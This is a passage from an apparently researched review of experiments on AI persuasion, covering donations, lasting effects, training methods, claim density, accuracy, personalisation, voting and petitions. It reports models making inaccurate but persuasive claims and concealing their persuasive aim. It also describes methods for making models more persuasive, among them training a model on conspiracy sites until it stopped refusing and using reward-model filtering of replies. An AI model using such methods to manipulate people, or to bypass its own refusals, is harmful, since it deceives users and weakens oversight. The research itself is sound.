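Most of the extra money came from larger gifts. Among people who donated, the average gift was 12.9 points larger with the model than with the canvassers. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 points higher with the model. Even if all of those additional donors had given the whole pound, they would have raised the average by 6 points, less than half of the model's lead.

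The people being persuaded also rated their partner on seven techniques that might encourage giving, such as stirring emotion, asking for a small commitment before a larger one, and helping someone plan when and how to act. The model scored higher than the canvassers on all seven, with its largest lead on helping people plan, although it was instructed to focus on what donations achieve. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people who felt convinced may have rated their partner highly on everything. This possibility makes the ratings weak evidence about which technique raised the money.

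### What was left months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited all the persuadees to a follow-up survey. From the attitude experiments, 2,782 people responded and rated the same statements again, five to ten months after their conversations. The researchers did not preregister this survey, but they reused the statistical models they had preregistered for the original experiments.

| | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect at follow-up (95% interval) |
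|---|---|---|
| Models | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp (−1.1 to 1.9) |
| Models' lead | 5.6 pp | 1.5 pp (0.5 to 2.4) |

Both columns use only the conversations that people rated again. The models kept about 14% of their effect, compared with 36% to 42% after one month in the earlier research on GPT-4o. The two studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that opinions keep moving back toward where they started well after the first few weeks.

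The models' remaining effect was small but statistically significant, while the humans' was too small to detect. The survey supports the conclusion that the models began with a larger effect and kept some of their lead. It does not establish that persuasion by a model fades more slowly, because the humans' interval extends to 1.9 points, which would be about a quarter of their original effect and a larger share than the models kept.

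The result could also have been misleading if one group had been more willing to return than the other, but return rates did not differ between people who had talked with a model and those who had talked with a human. The models' lead also held when the researchers adjusted for the kinds of people who had dropped out.

They found no lasting difference in donations. About four and a half months after the original conversation, persuadees received another £1 and again chose how much to give. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. People who had talked with the model gave 1.4 percentage points more than those who had talked with a canvasser (interval −2.2 to 5.0), compared with 14.7 points more originally. This might not matter to a fundraiser who collects the money at the end of the conversation, but it gives charities little reason to expect a lasting change in generosity.

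### Objections and replies

Clark calls the June results "definitive" for persuasion in text. Linch accepts that the models did better in these experiments, but considers the set-ups contrived. Several features of the experiments could have helped the models do better against these people than they would in other settings.

The chat software prevented everyone from copying and pasting. Human persuaders also could not type while waiting for a reply, so they had to compose each message from scratch after reading the last one. Hackenburg and colleagues say they wanted to stop people from pasting in AI-written text, which would have spoiled the comparison, but they concede that the restrictions may have slowed the humans down. This matters because the model lost its lead over the coached debaters when it was slowed down. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers might do better than the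 debaters did, though nobody tested that.

Tiredness is a less convincing explanation for the models' lead. Many human persuaders held several conversations in a row, but they did not become less effective over time. Persuadees also waited longer for a human partner, but the researchers found that this did not change the models' lead either.

The people being persuaded were volunteers paid to have the conversation, and an automatic check removed anyone who did not engage with the task. In ordinary life people can ignore a message. Simon thinks that getting someone's attention is difficult, and that shifting a view they already hold is even harder. Using a paid, attentive audience limits what the results imply about campaigns, but it does less to explain why models beat humans, because both had the same kind of audience.

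Dropouts could still have biased the results. Between 3.5% and 5.0% of persuadees left after being matched with a partner but before giving a final answer. In the debater and coaching experiments, fewer left when their partner was a model. The researchers recalculated the results under extreme assumptions about those who left, and the models remained ahead.

The experiments also all took place in writing, between strangers. A voice, a face or a reputation might help a human more than a model, especially in a courtroom or a negotiation. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that this is an open question, but they cite two reasons not to expect a large advantage. Earlier research found political videos only slightly more persuasive than the same content in text, and another team found that skilled, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. We can't infer much from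 either finding about persuasion by someone people already trust, such as a doctor or an old friend, who has an advantage that the strangers in these experiments lacked.

The experiments also included no experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, who might rely less on facts than debaters do and more on rapport. Some evidence suggests that this would not help them catch up with the models. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying mainly on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on facts, and the models outperformed them by 6.0 points. But the persuaders chose and described their own strategies, and an experienced salesperson may tell a better story than a debater or a randomly chosen member of the public.

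Linch's most specific complaint is that the June version overstates the result of the donation experiment, because the canvassers were competing for fractions of a pound. The objection is fair, since AppcoUK's past donors to Save the Children gave an average of £36.50 each, and people may be much more willing to give away a bonus they have just received than their own money. Hackenburg and colleagues also call the stakes low, and say that the results might differ for larger or regular donations and for votes. So the experiment shows that a model can affect what people do with a small sum, but the threefold advantage may not carry over to ordinary fundraising.

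The researchers have published the data and code needed to reproduce their statistics, but only 24 of the conversations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that funded the research and employs several of the researchers, does not allow them to share the rest, because the conversations often contain personal information and because someone could use transcripts labeled with their results to train a more persuasive model. These are good reasons, but other researchers still cannot read most of the conversations and judge what the models did better.

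### How far "superhuman" applies

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, summarises the finding as the best AIs now beating "the best humans we can find". The experiments come close to supporting this, if "we" means researchers recruiting people for a typed conversation. The models were more persuasive on average than the debaters and canvassers, and at most a handful of individuals could have matched them. The models were therefore superhuman in the middle sense, better than the best experts available for the test, at one task, which was changing a stranger's view in a single written conversation of about 15 minutes.

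Linch nevertheless places today's AI between the median person and the median professional. The two judgements are compatible, because Linch is rating a much wider set of abilities, including building relationships, holding the attention of a mass audience and making an ideology attractive. Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure any of these. Linch also gives more weight to how little influence AI seems to have in the world than to experiments.

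The experiments also don't support the strictest meaning, that the models are more persuasive than any human could be. The best-prepared people in them had spent 16 paid hours on the issues and eight hours with the coaching tool, and the researchers could not know how much more persuasive a person could become.

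## Experiments on what makes a model persuasive

Language models become more persuasive when developers train them differently or when someone instructs them to argue with facts. Making them larger seems to help less, and giving them personal data about the person they are talking to helps very little. Researchers think a model's persuasiveness depends mainly on how many factual claims it can fit into a conversation, although none of their experiments changed that number alone.

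### Size, training, instructions and personal data

The largest body of evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the project that compared single messages with conversations. It reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults discussed a total of 707 political statements with 19 models. The researchers randomly varied the model, its instructions, whether it had extra help in persuading and whether it received personal data, so they could estimate the effect of each change separately.

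The table shows the main gains in persuasiveness and how persuasive the models were without each change. Three of the gains have 95% confidence intervals. Open models are models anyone can download and retrain.

| Change | Gain | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the main training | 1.59 pp (1.07 to 2.13) | 10.6 pp |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.50 pp | 8.6 pp |
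| A reward model that picks the replies of open models | 2.32 pp | 7.3 pp |
| A reward model that picks the replies of commercial models | 0.63 pp | 9.8 pp |
| An instruction to argue with information | 2.29 pp (1.84 to 2.75) | 8.3 pp |
| Personal data about the persuadee | 0.43 pp (0.22 to 0.64) | 8.5 pp |

The researchers measured a model's size by the computing power used in its main stage of training. To isolate the effect of size, they gave open models of very different sizes the same conversational training. Among these models, each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.83 points. Among commercial models, which differ in much besides size, the estimate was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Developers also keep their computing power secret, so the researchers relied on outside estimates. Their prediction that a hundredfold increase would add 3.19 points is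 therefore rough.

Post-training is any training that follows the main stage and shapes how a model behaves. The researchers compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which they treated as equal in size. The later version was 3.50 points more persuasive, a larger gain than they predict from a hundredfold increase in size. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, although both are probably much larger. The comparison suggests that post-training matters a great deal, but the researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed, so they could not tell which part of post-training matters.

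More capable models are not reliably more persuasive either. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people. xAI's Grok 4 was the least persuasive model overall in both experiments, although the company reported that it had scored about twice as high as an earlier OpenAI model on a broad test of expert knowledge. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

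In the 2025 experiments, each model also received one of eight instructions. The basic one was just to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, point out that similar people agreed, or argue in the style of a parliamentary debate. One was to use deep canvassing, which means drawing out someone's views at length before arguing. Another described every strategy and let the model choose.

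Telling the models to give facts and evidence worked best, making them 27% more persuasive than the basic instruction did. Telling them to use moral appeals or deep canvassing worked significantly worse than the basic instruction. This result reflects how these models carried out the instructions, since human canvassers have durably changed people's attitudes through long conversations.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what someone could achieve by combining all these methods. They used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasiveness, based on their combination of model, training, instruction and personal data. The average effect in those conversations was 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp across all conditions. Among people who initially disagreed, the averages were 26.1 pp and 15.2 pp.

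### How researchers trained models to persuade

One of the researchers' two methods of training for persuasion was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. They selected about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment and trained open models to reproduce them. This added 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

The other method used a reward model, a separate model that scores possible replies. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's view would move. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest score. This filtered out weaker replies but did not train the persuading model.

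The filter raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, from about 6 to about 9 points, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. But the filter was a version of GPT-4o trained on tens of thousands of conversations with measured results, so someone with only a laptop would need a substitute for both the model and the data.

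The filter added much less to the persuasiveness of commercial models. The researchers suggest that these models write more uniform drafts, which leaves the filter with less to choose from.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had more success with imitation. They asked 835 people in the United States to read short texts on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny. The researchers started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that someone had altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to make texts more persuasive, so they first trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied, then trained it to imitate the arguments from Anthropic's 2024 test. Finally, they gave it pairs of those arguments and trained it to prefer the more persuasive one.

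The model's texts were more persuasive after it learned to imitate the arguments than after conspiracy training alone. The standardised difference was 0.30, on much the same scale as Hedges' g. The final stage added 0.03, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

Imitation may have helped in this study and not in the 2025 experiments because the models had different starting points. Hackenburg and colleagues' open models could already argue on request, whereas Dalmiere and colleagues' model had just learned to write like a conspiracy website and had more to gain from good examples. The final stage may have added little because it reused the same arguments. Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister the study, and their data violated some assumptions of the planned statistical test, so the exact figures are less reliable than those from the larger experiments.

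### Why information might give models an advantage

Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation, whether true or false. For the 2025 study, GPT-4o counted 466,769 claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in a sample of 198 messages, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87.

Models made more claims when instructed to argue with information. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made over 25 per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Instructions that produced more claims also tended to change opinions more, by about 0.30 points for each additional claim. Because models write much faster than people, they can make many more claims in the same conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore suggested in 2025 that models might surpass even elite human persuaders.

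The number of claims explains some of the results better than others. The most persuasive conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, compared with 5.6 across all conditions. At 0.30 points each, the 17 extra claims would add about 5 points, most of the observed gain of 6.5. But the reward model added only 1.15 claims to the open models' conversations, which would account for about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain. Most of the reward model's benefit must have come from something else, unless the claims it favoured were unusually persuasive.

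The 2026 experiments against debaters tested this more directly. In some conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the model to human throughput, the amount of text a person produces in a given time. The software delayed each reply by about 92 seconds, and the instructions set a word limit.

Models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the limit every day to bring the overall average close to that of the debaters. They used this formula:

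next limit = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. The target was 51 words. If a model had averaged 60 words by the halfway point, its next limit would be (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 42 words.

The limited models averaged 55 words per reply instead of 294 and made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37. Their lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

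The researchers then compared 13 groups, made up of different kinds of human persuaders and versions of the models. Groups that made more claims were more persuasive on average. A line fitted to the 13 group averages, on a scale where each doubling of the number of claims counts equally, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness (R² = 0.89).

They also tested whether the models won by sounding more certain. Schoenegger and colleagues had linked emphatic language to the models' advantage in their quiz experiments. But against the debaters, the models used fewer emphatic words than people did, and adjusting for such language did not reduce the models' lead.

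### Weaknesses in the information explanation

A characteristic can predict the averages closely, and so have a high R², but still be a poor guide to who will change their mind. Each average combines hundreds of conversations, which removes most of the differences between people.

The 13 groups also form clusters. Models without limits make many claims, while people and limited models make far fewer, so any other difference between the clusters could also produce a high R². Total words are an obvious candidate, but claims had the stronger association with persuasion when the researchers analysed both together. R² was also 0.89 among the human groups alone, but there were only four of them, and a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.06, just short of significance.

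When the models were limited, persuadees saw less text, waited longer for it, and rated their partner as more human. The experiment did not test the shorter replies and the delay separately. Persuadees rated the limited models about 11.8 points lower on both the strength of their arguments and how much they had learned from them, but only 6 to 7 points lower on enjoyment and on feeling understood. This fits the information explanation, but persuadees may also have rated the arguments as weaker because their own views had moved less.

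The tie with the debaters is also hard to explain by claim density alone, since the limited models should then have kept a lead. The debaters made 54% more claims after coaching, but this was only 1.6 more per conversation, which implies that they then made about 4.6. The limited models made about 12 and were no more persuasive. The models' conversations were also longer, at 6.4 turns against the debaters' 4.7, so matching the length of each message did not match the total amount of text.

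A statistical comparison that adjusted for the number of claims gives a similar result. At the same claim density, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than models when the limited models were included (interval −0.1 to 3.0) and 0.9 points less persuasive when they were excluded (−3.0 to 1.1). Neither difference is statistically significant. The limits show that the models' lead over these debaters depended on producing long replies quickly, but the evidence that the lead came from making more claims is weaker.

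Hackenburg and colleagues list three ways in which many claims could persuade, and their data cannot separate them:

- Each claim might move the person a little further.
- A long list might be more likely to include the one argument that this person finds convincing.
- People might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without weighing each one.

If people are looking for one convincing argument, a persuader who could guess it in advance would need only a few claims, but if they are impressed by quantity, weak or repetitive arguments might work almost as well as good ones. An experiment could test these explanations by keeping message length constant and varying the number, quality and repetition of the claims.

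Newer models also responded differently to the instruction that had worked best in 2025. Chen and colleagues tested this information instruction in August 2025 and again that November. The models argued about raising the US minimum wage to $15 an hour or letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. The table shows how much each model increased the share of people who agreed with it, compared with a control group.

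| Model | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (August) | 17.1 pp | 12.7 pp |
| GPT-5 (November) | 20.4 pp | 11.0 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (August) | 18.5 pp | 19.2 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (November) | 17.4 pp | 20.3 pp |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (August) | 16.4 pp | 18.2 pp |
| Gemini 3 (November) | 15.9 pp | 13.6 pp |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 pp | 15.6 pp |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 pp | 13.7 pp |

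Overall, the information instruction made no clear difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that it helps Claude and Grok but harms GPT. The evidence of harm is stronger, because GPT's persuasive effect fell considerably in both experiments. In August, Claude and Grok each gained less than one point, and the standard error of each estimate (the typical size of its chance error) was more than one point. Their November gains were larger but also uncertain.

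This does not refute the claim-density explanation, because Chen and colleagues did not count claims. Newer models may already offer plenty of facts when told only to persuade, so the instruction would add little. That would not explain why GPT became less persuasive.

They asked GPT-5.2 to rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten persuasive techniques. Named sources and numbers had no detectable association with changes in opinion. Suggestions for action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest positive association, and GPT-5 made them unusually often under the plain instruction. The suggestions may not have persuaded anyone, since a model may be more likely to make them to someone who already seems receptive.

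In an experiment on elections, Lin and colleagues forbade a model to use facts and concluded that facts help it persuade. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban could make the model's replies worse in other ways.

### Persuasiveness and accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, a version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100. The average was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for counting a claim as accurate. The ratings correlated at 0.84 with the professional fact-checkers' ratings. The fact-checkers saw messages from only one version of GPT-4o, so the model's ratings may be less reliable for messages from other models.

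Several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Under the information instruction, 62% of claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. If the information instruction raised the number of claims from 10 to 25, the number of accurate claims would roughly double, from about 8 to about 16, and the number of false or misleading claims would more than quadruple, from about 2 to 9 or 10.

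OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o lowered the share of accurate claims by 12.5 percentage points, and the reward model lowered it by 2.2 points in open models. In the most persuasive conversations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conditions.

More persuasive models are not always less accurate, though. Among the open models with the same conversational training, larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. Supervised fine-tuning raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points without making the models less persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less so. A developer could therefore improve accuracy without necessarily giving up persuasiveness.

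False claims might themselves persuade people, or they might be a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the largest Llama model to fabricate information, it did not become more persuasive, which they take as some evidence that false claims are a by-product. But the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test could hardly have detected a benefit from lying. In Anthropic's 2024 test of written arguments, the prompt that let models invent facts produced the most persuasive arguments.

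By 2026 the evidence suggested that people did not discount false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. The total number of claims also predicted average persuasion in the 13 groups better than the number of accurate claims did, with an R² of 0.89 compared with 0.75.

Persuadees rarely seemed to notice inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only weakly (0.05) with persuadees' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. These are correlations, so they don't prove that replacing a true claim with a false one would leave the effect unchanged. But they give little reason to expect that audiences' reactions will prevent a persuasive model from making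 inaccurate claims.

### Why studies disagree about personal data

The 2025 experiments tested three ways of personalising messages, or fitting them to facts known about the person addressed. The first put the person's initial rating and written reasons into the model's instructions. The second included such information, along with nine further details such as age, education and party, in the conversations used for supervised fine-tuning. The third gave the same information to the reward model when it chose between replies. No method added more than one point in any experiment, and the average gain of 0.43 points was about 5% of the effect without personal data.

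Other researchers have reported larger benefits of personalisation. Dalmiere and colleagues write that Matz and colleagues ran four studies with 1,788 people and found ChatGPT's messages on subjects such as exercise, the environment and charitable giving significantly more influential when they matched people's preferences. Dalmiere and colleagues also cite the 81.2% figure from the GPT-4 debates as a benefit of personalisation, although it compares GPT-4 with a human, not with GPT-4 without the data.

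In their own experiment, Dalmiere and colleagues gave every model each reader's age, gender, education, ethnicity, employment and politics, along with a personal value important to that reader. GPT-4's personalised texts changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did. The experiment had no unpersonalised version for comparison, so it cannot measure what the data added, but it shows that personal data is not enough to make a text persuasive.

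The studies disagree less when they compare the same model with and without the data. The corrected estimate from the GPT-4 debates is consistent with no benefit, a small one or a large one. The 2025 study was large enough to detect a small benefit and to rule out a large one for the methods it tested.

The format may explain some of the rest. A writer can't tailor a single message to its reader without knowing something about that person beforehand. In a conversation, people reveal their concerns, so a model can respond to them without a personal profile.

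Personalisation also works only if different people respond to different arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues take the small benefit of personalisation as a sign that people mostly respond in similar ways. The benefit may also be small because a short questionnaire does not reveal which argument will work on someone. None of these experiments used the much more detailed knowledge a chatbot might gather over months of private conversation.

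### Persuasion that nobody asked for

In most of these experiments, the researchers told the model to persuade. Sam Altman is concerned about models that influence people without anyone intending it. Studying that requires a different test, and two studies have examined how often models try to persuade.

In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 1,000 arguments on harmless topics from Anthropic's collection of persuasive arguments, after removing the deliberately deceptive ones. They tested the model on 600 statements with a simulated user who doubted each one, and never asked the model to persuade. They counted how often its first reply tried to persuade the user to accept the statement.

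| Type of statement | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless fact | 91% | 93% |
| Harmless opinion | 59% | 72% |
| Controversial | 78% | 77% |
| Conspiracy theory | 23% | 59% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Clearly harmful | 0% | 4% |

The increase for conspiracy theories is surprising because none of the training arguments dealt with harmful subjects. Every training example presented a claim followed by an argument for it, so the model may simply have learned to defend any claim it was given. Even so, a company that trains a model to sell products or encourage exercise could also make it argue for other things, including conspiracy theories.

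The researchers also tried steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, to make it behave as if it were evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up. Steering did not reliably increase persuasion attempts, but fine-tuning the model on examples of evil behaviour raised the rate of attempts for clearly harmful statements from 0% to 82%. All of these results come from one small model, and the study did not measure whether the attempts succeeded.

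In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasive techniques in everyday advice. They simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, based on questions from four Reddit forums on topics such as politics and mental health. Although not told to persuade, the models used at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular comments that people had written on the same Reddit posts.

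Much of this difference depends on what counts as a technique. The list included encouragement, framing and appeals to logic, so a clear explanation or a kind word could qualify. Logical appeals were the most common technique, appearing in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of the human comments. Human comments used negative emotions and personal testimony more often than the models' replies did. In conversations about mental health, 53.1% of the models' replies included encouragement.

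Both studies used simulated users, so neither could measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. Poungpeth and colleagues suggest that the models' reliance on logic and evidence may help explain why people see them as objective. If so, people may be less guarded with a chatbot that gives advice than with one that openly argues for a side. Testing that would require real users and a comparison group.

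## Experiments on votes, political action and conspiracy beliefs

Language models can change how people intend to vote, and they can get people to sign petitions and give small sums to charity. They can also talk people into or out of conspiracy theories. None of the election experiments recorded how people voted. The conversations that change opinions most are not reliably the ones that lead to action.

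### Conversations about candidates

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned voters to talk with a model that argued for one of two candidates in an upcoming national election. The candidates were Kamala Harris and Donald Trump in the United States, Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre in Canada, and Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki in Poland.

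The American participants rated their preference on a 100-point scale about two months before the 2024 election and wrote down their reasons. The researchers gave these reasons to the model, which chatted with each participant for about six minutes, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* The publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), adds that the researchers instructed the model to be positive, respectful and factual, and that participants knew it would try to persuade them.

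The table shows how far the models moved people who had initially preferred the other candidate. The last row gives the average change among participants in a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics.

| Experiment | Participants | Shift towards the model's side |
|---|---|---|
| United States, model for Harris | 2,306 in both US groups | 3.9 points |
| United States, model for Trump | (as above) | 1.5 points |
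| Canada | 1,530 | about 10 points |
| Poland | 2,118 | about 10 points |
| Massachusetts ballot measure | about 500 | about 10 to 14 points |

The two American figures are for conversations about policy and come from *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), an account from Cornell University, where two of the senior researchers work. Smithsonian magazine reports a pro-Trump shift of more than two points. People who already agreed with the model became slightly firmer in their preference.

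The American effects may have been smaller because Trump was running for the third time and voters had little left to learn about him. The large effect on psychedelics fits this explanation. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* also reports that people who knew less about politics were easier to persuade. But the experiments did not test this explanation directly, and the three countries differ in many other ways.

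David Rand, one of the senior researchers, also told the news agency AFP that when the team asked people how they would vote if the election were that day, about one in ten in Canada and Poland switched, and about one in 25 in the United States (*AI chatbots can influence voters*, Vanguard, 2025). About a third of the American effect remained a month later, which would be roughly 1.3 of the 3.9 points.

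Rand himself stressed that intending to vote for a candidate is not the same as doing so. Someone who leans towards a new candidate after a chat may return to their original choice or stay home on election day. They will also hear from the other side, whereas each participant in the experiment heard from only one model.

### What worked, and which side was less accurate

The models' most common tactics were politeness and evidence. Conversations about policy were more persuasive than conversations about the candidates' personalities, and the models were much less persuasive when the researchers forbade them to use facts.

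Most of the models' claims were accurate, but in all three countries the models arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims. The researchers checked the claims with another AI model. Because that model could have been politically biased, they also had politically balanced groups of ordinary people judge accuracy, and the difference remained.

Rand told AFP that models probably mirror their training data, since many studies have found that right-leaning material online tends to be less accurate. His colleague Gordon Pennycook compared the result with research showing that right-leaning social media users share more inaccurate information. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments can't confirm it because they did not vary the models' training data. Inaccuracy also gave the right-leaning side no obvious advantage. In the United States, the model arguing for Trump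 was less accurate and shifted opposing voters less, although the two models were arguing with different voters.

### Comparing a chatbot with a campaign advert

Waldron reports that the 3.9-point shift towards Harris was about four times as large as the effect of adverts tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. That implies an advert had an effect of about one point, so the shift towards Trump would be about one and a half to two times the effect of an advert. The adverts and conversations were tested in separate studies, with different people and in different elections.

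Chen, Kalla and colleagues directly compared campaign adverts with a chatbot in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025). They randomly assigned 5,267 people to watch an advert of 30 to 60 seconds, talk with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or do neither. The topics were immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. Across all three, the adverts and the chatbot were almost equally persuasive, differing by 0.001 percentage points.

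This result does not contradict Lin and colleagues, who used other models and asked about candidates. But it makes the fourfold advantage hard to generalise, because comparisons within one experiment are more reliable than comparisons between experiments. If an advert of under a minute can persuade as well as a conversation, it may also be much easier for a campaign to get in front of voters.

Outside experts disagree about whether real effects would be larger or smaller than those in the experiments. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* (2025), Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist, argues that real effects are probably larger, because people use chatbots continually in daily life and may trust one more when it is built into a search engine or messaging service. Ethan Porter, a political scientist quoted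 in Smithsonian magazine, thinks it will be very hard to get people to engage with political chatbots.

Both could be right, since Quattrociocchi is talking about the effect on people who use a chatbot and Porter is talking about how many people will use one. If a campaign persuaded 1% of the other side's voters to have such a conversation, and one in 25 of them switched, it would win over 4 in every 10,000 of those voters, which would matter only in a very close race. American campaigns were already experimenting with AI text messages in 2026, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

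### Chatbots with no instruction to persuade

A chatbot might also influence voters without being told to campaign. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), American voters discussed Joe Biden and Donald Trump with chatbots that had no instruction to favour either man, and the voters' preferences moved towards Biden.

The control group answered five political questions instead of talking to a chatbot. This is a weaker comparison than a neutral conversation, because discussing the candidates for several minutes could have caused part of the shift, whatever the chatbot said. The researchers also asked people how much the conversation had influenced them, but people can't report influence they didn't notice.

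*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) describes an experiment in which Democrats and Republicans used a chatbot while making decisions about American policies and about how to divide money between four areas of government. Without telling them, the researchers gave some people a liberal chatbot, some a conservative one and some a neutral one. This design separates the effect of a model's political slant from the effect of the conversation itself. People's decisions tended to move towards the slant of the chatbot they had used.

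All participants talked to a chatbot, so comparing the slanted and neutral versions shows the effect of the slant. However, the researchers chose that slant, so the experiment shows how a biased assistant can influence people, not how biased ordinary chatbots are. *Hidden Persuaders* is closer to everyday use but has the weaker control group. Together, the two studies support part of Sam Altman's concern, that a model can influence people without being told to persuade them. Neither tests the rest, which is about the accumulated effect of many conversations.

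### Signing petitions and giving money

Voting is an action, and experiments on petitions suggest that people's actions do not simply follow from their opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues ran two of these experiments in September 2025 and March 2026, with 14,779 people in the UK. The petitions were about causes such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the welfare of pigs. Conversations lasted about seven minutes, and the researchers told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. This makes the experiments closer to manipulation than Lin and colleagues' election study, in which participants knew the model's aim.

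The first experiment also measured three ways people could help the organisation behind the petition. Talking with a persuading model led people to give it an average of 8p more from their bonus, an increase of 4.9 percentage points. This was far smaller than the 21-point increase in the Save the Children experiment, where the model asked for a donation rather than a signature. People who had talked with a persuading model were also 11.3 points more likely to let the organisation keep money they had raised when they were offered another charity. The effect on a tedious clicking task that raised money was small, and it was no longer significant when the child poverty petition was excluded.

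In the second experiment, the models raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 points, compared with 12.8 in the first. The newer models may have been better at it, but the researchers had also changed two of the petitions and most of the instructions. They now tested eight strategies:

| Strategy | Instruction to the model | Effect on signing |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Choose freely among the other seven | 23.7 pp |
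| Planning | Help the person decide when, where and how to act | 21.2 pp |
| Growing commitment | Lead from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge | 20.6 pp |
| Emotion | Arouse empathy and moral outrage | 16.2 to 20.6 pp |
| Identity | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 pp |
| Regret | Ask how the person would feel after doing nothing | 16.2 to 20.6 pp |
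| Facts about impact | Show what one person's action achieves | 16.2 to 20.6 pp |
| Facts about the issue | Give evidence that the cause is important and urgent | 16.2 pp |

Facts about the issue had worked best in the earlier research on attitudes, and they were again among the best strategies for raising support for the petition, but they produced the fewest signatures. In the first experiment, the instruction to use facts had raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random mix of other instructions, but the two had almost the same effect on signing, at 12 and 13 points respectively.

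The effect of facts on attitudes could come from learning. In both experiments, when people said they had learned more from a conversation, it also tended to change their opinions more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85. The correlations between learning and signing were slightly negative and not statistically significant.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer an explanation from research on elections, which distinguishes changing people's minds from mobilising those who already agree. In their data, opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. Someone who already opposes facial recognition may need a reason to sign now, but doesn't need more evidence against it.

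If elections work the same way, the most important conversations might be with a candidate's own supporters. Lin and colleagues found that these supporters' preferences changed only slightly, but a model could still affect the result by getting more of them to vote, which candidate ratings would not measure.

### How far attitude studies can be trusted on behaviour

The effect of a type of conversation on support for a petition was not significantly correlated with its effect on signing in either experiment. This analysis compared types of conversation, not individuals, so people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign than those who didn't.

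A campaign that chose its strategy based on what changed attitudes most in studies could collect fewer signatures than it would have with another strategy. Similarly, finding that a model is more persuasive than debaters on policy questions doesn't show that it would also get more people to act.

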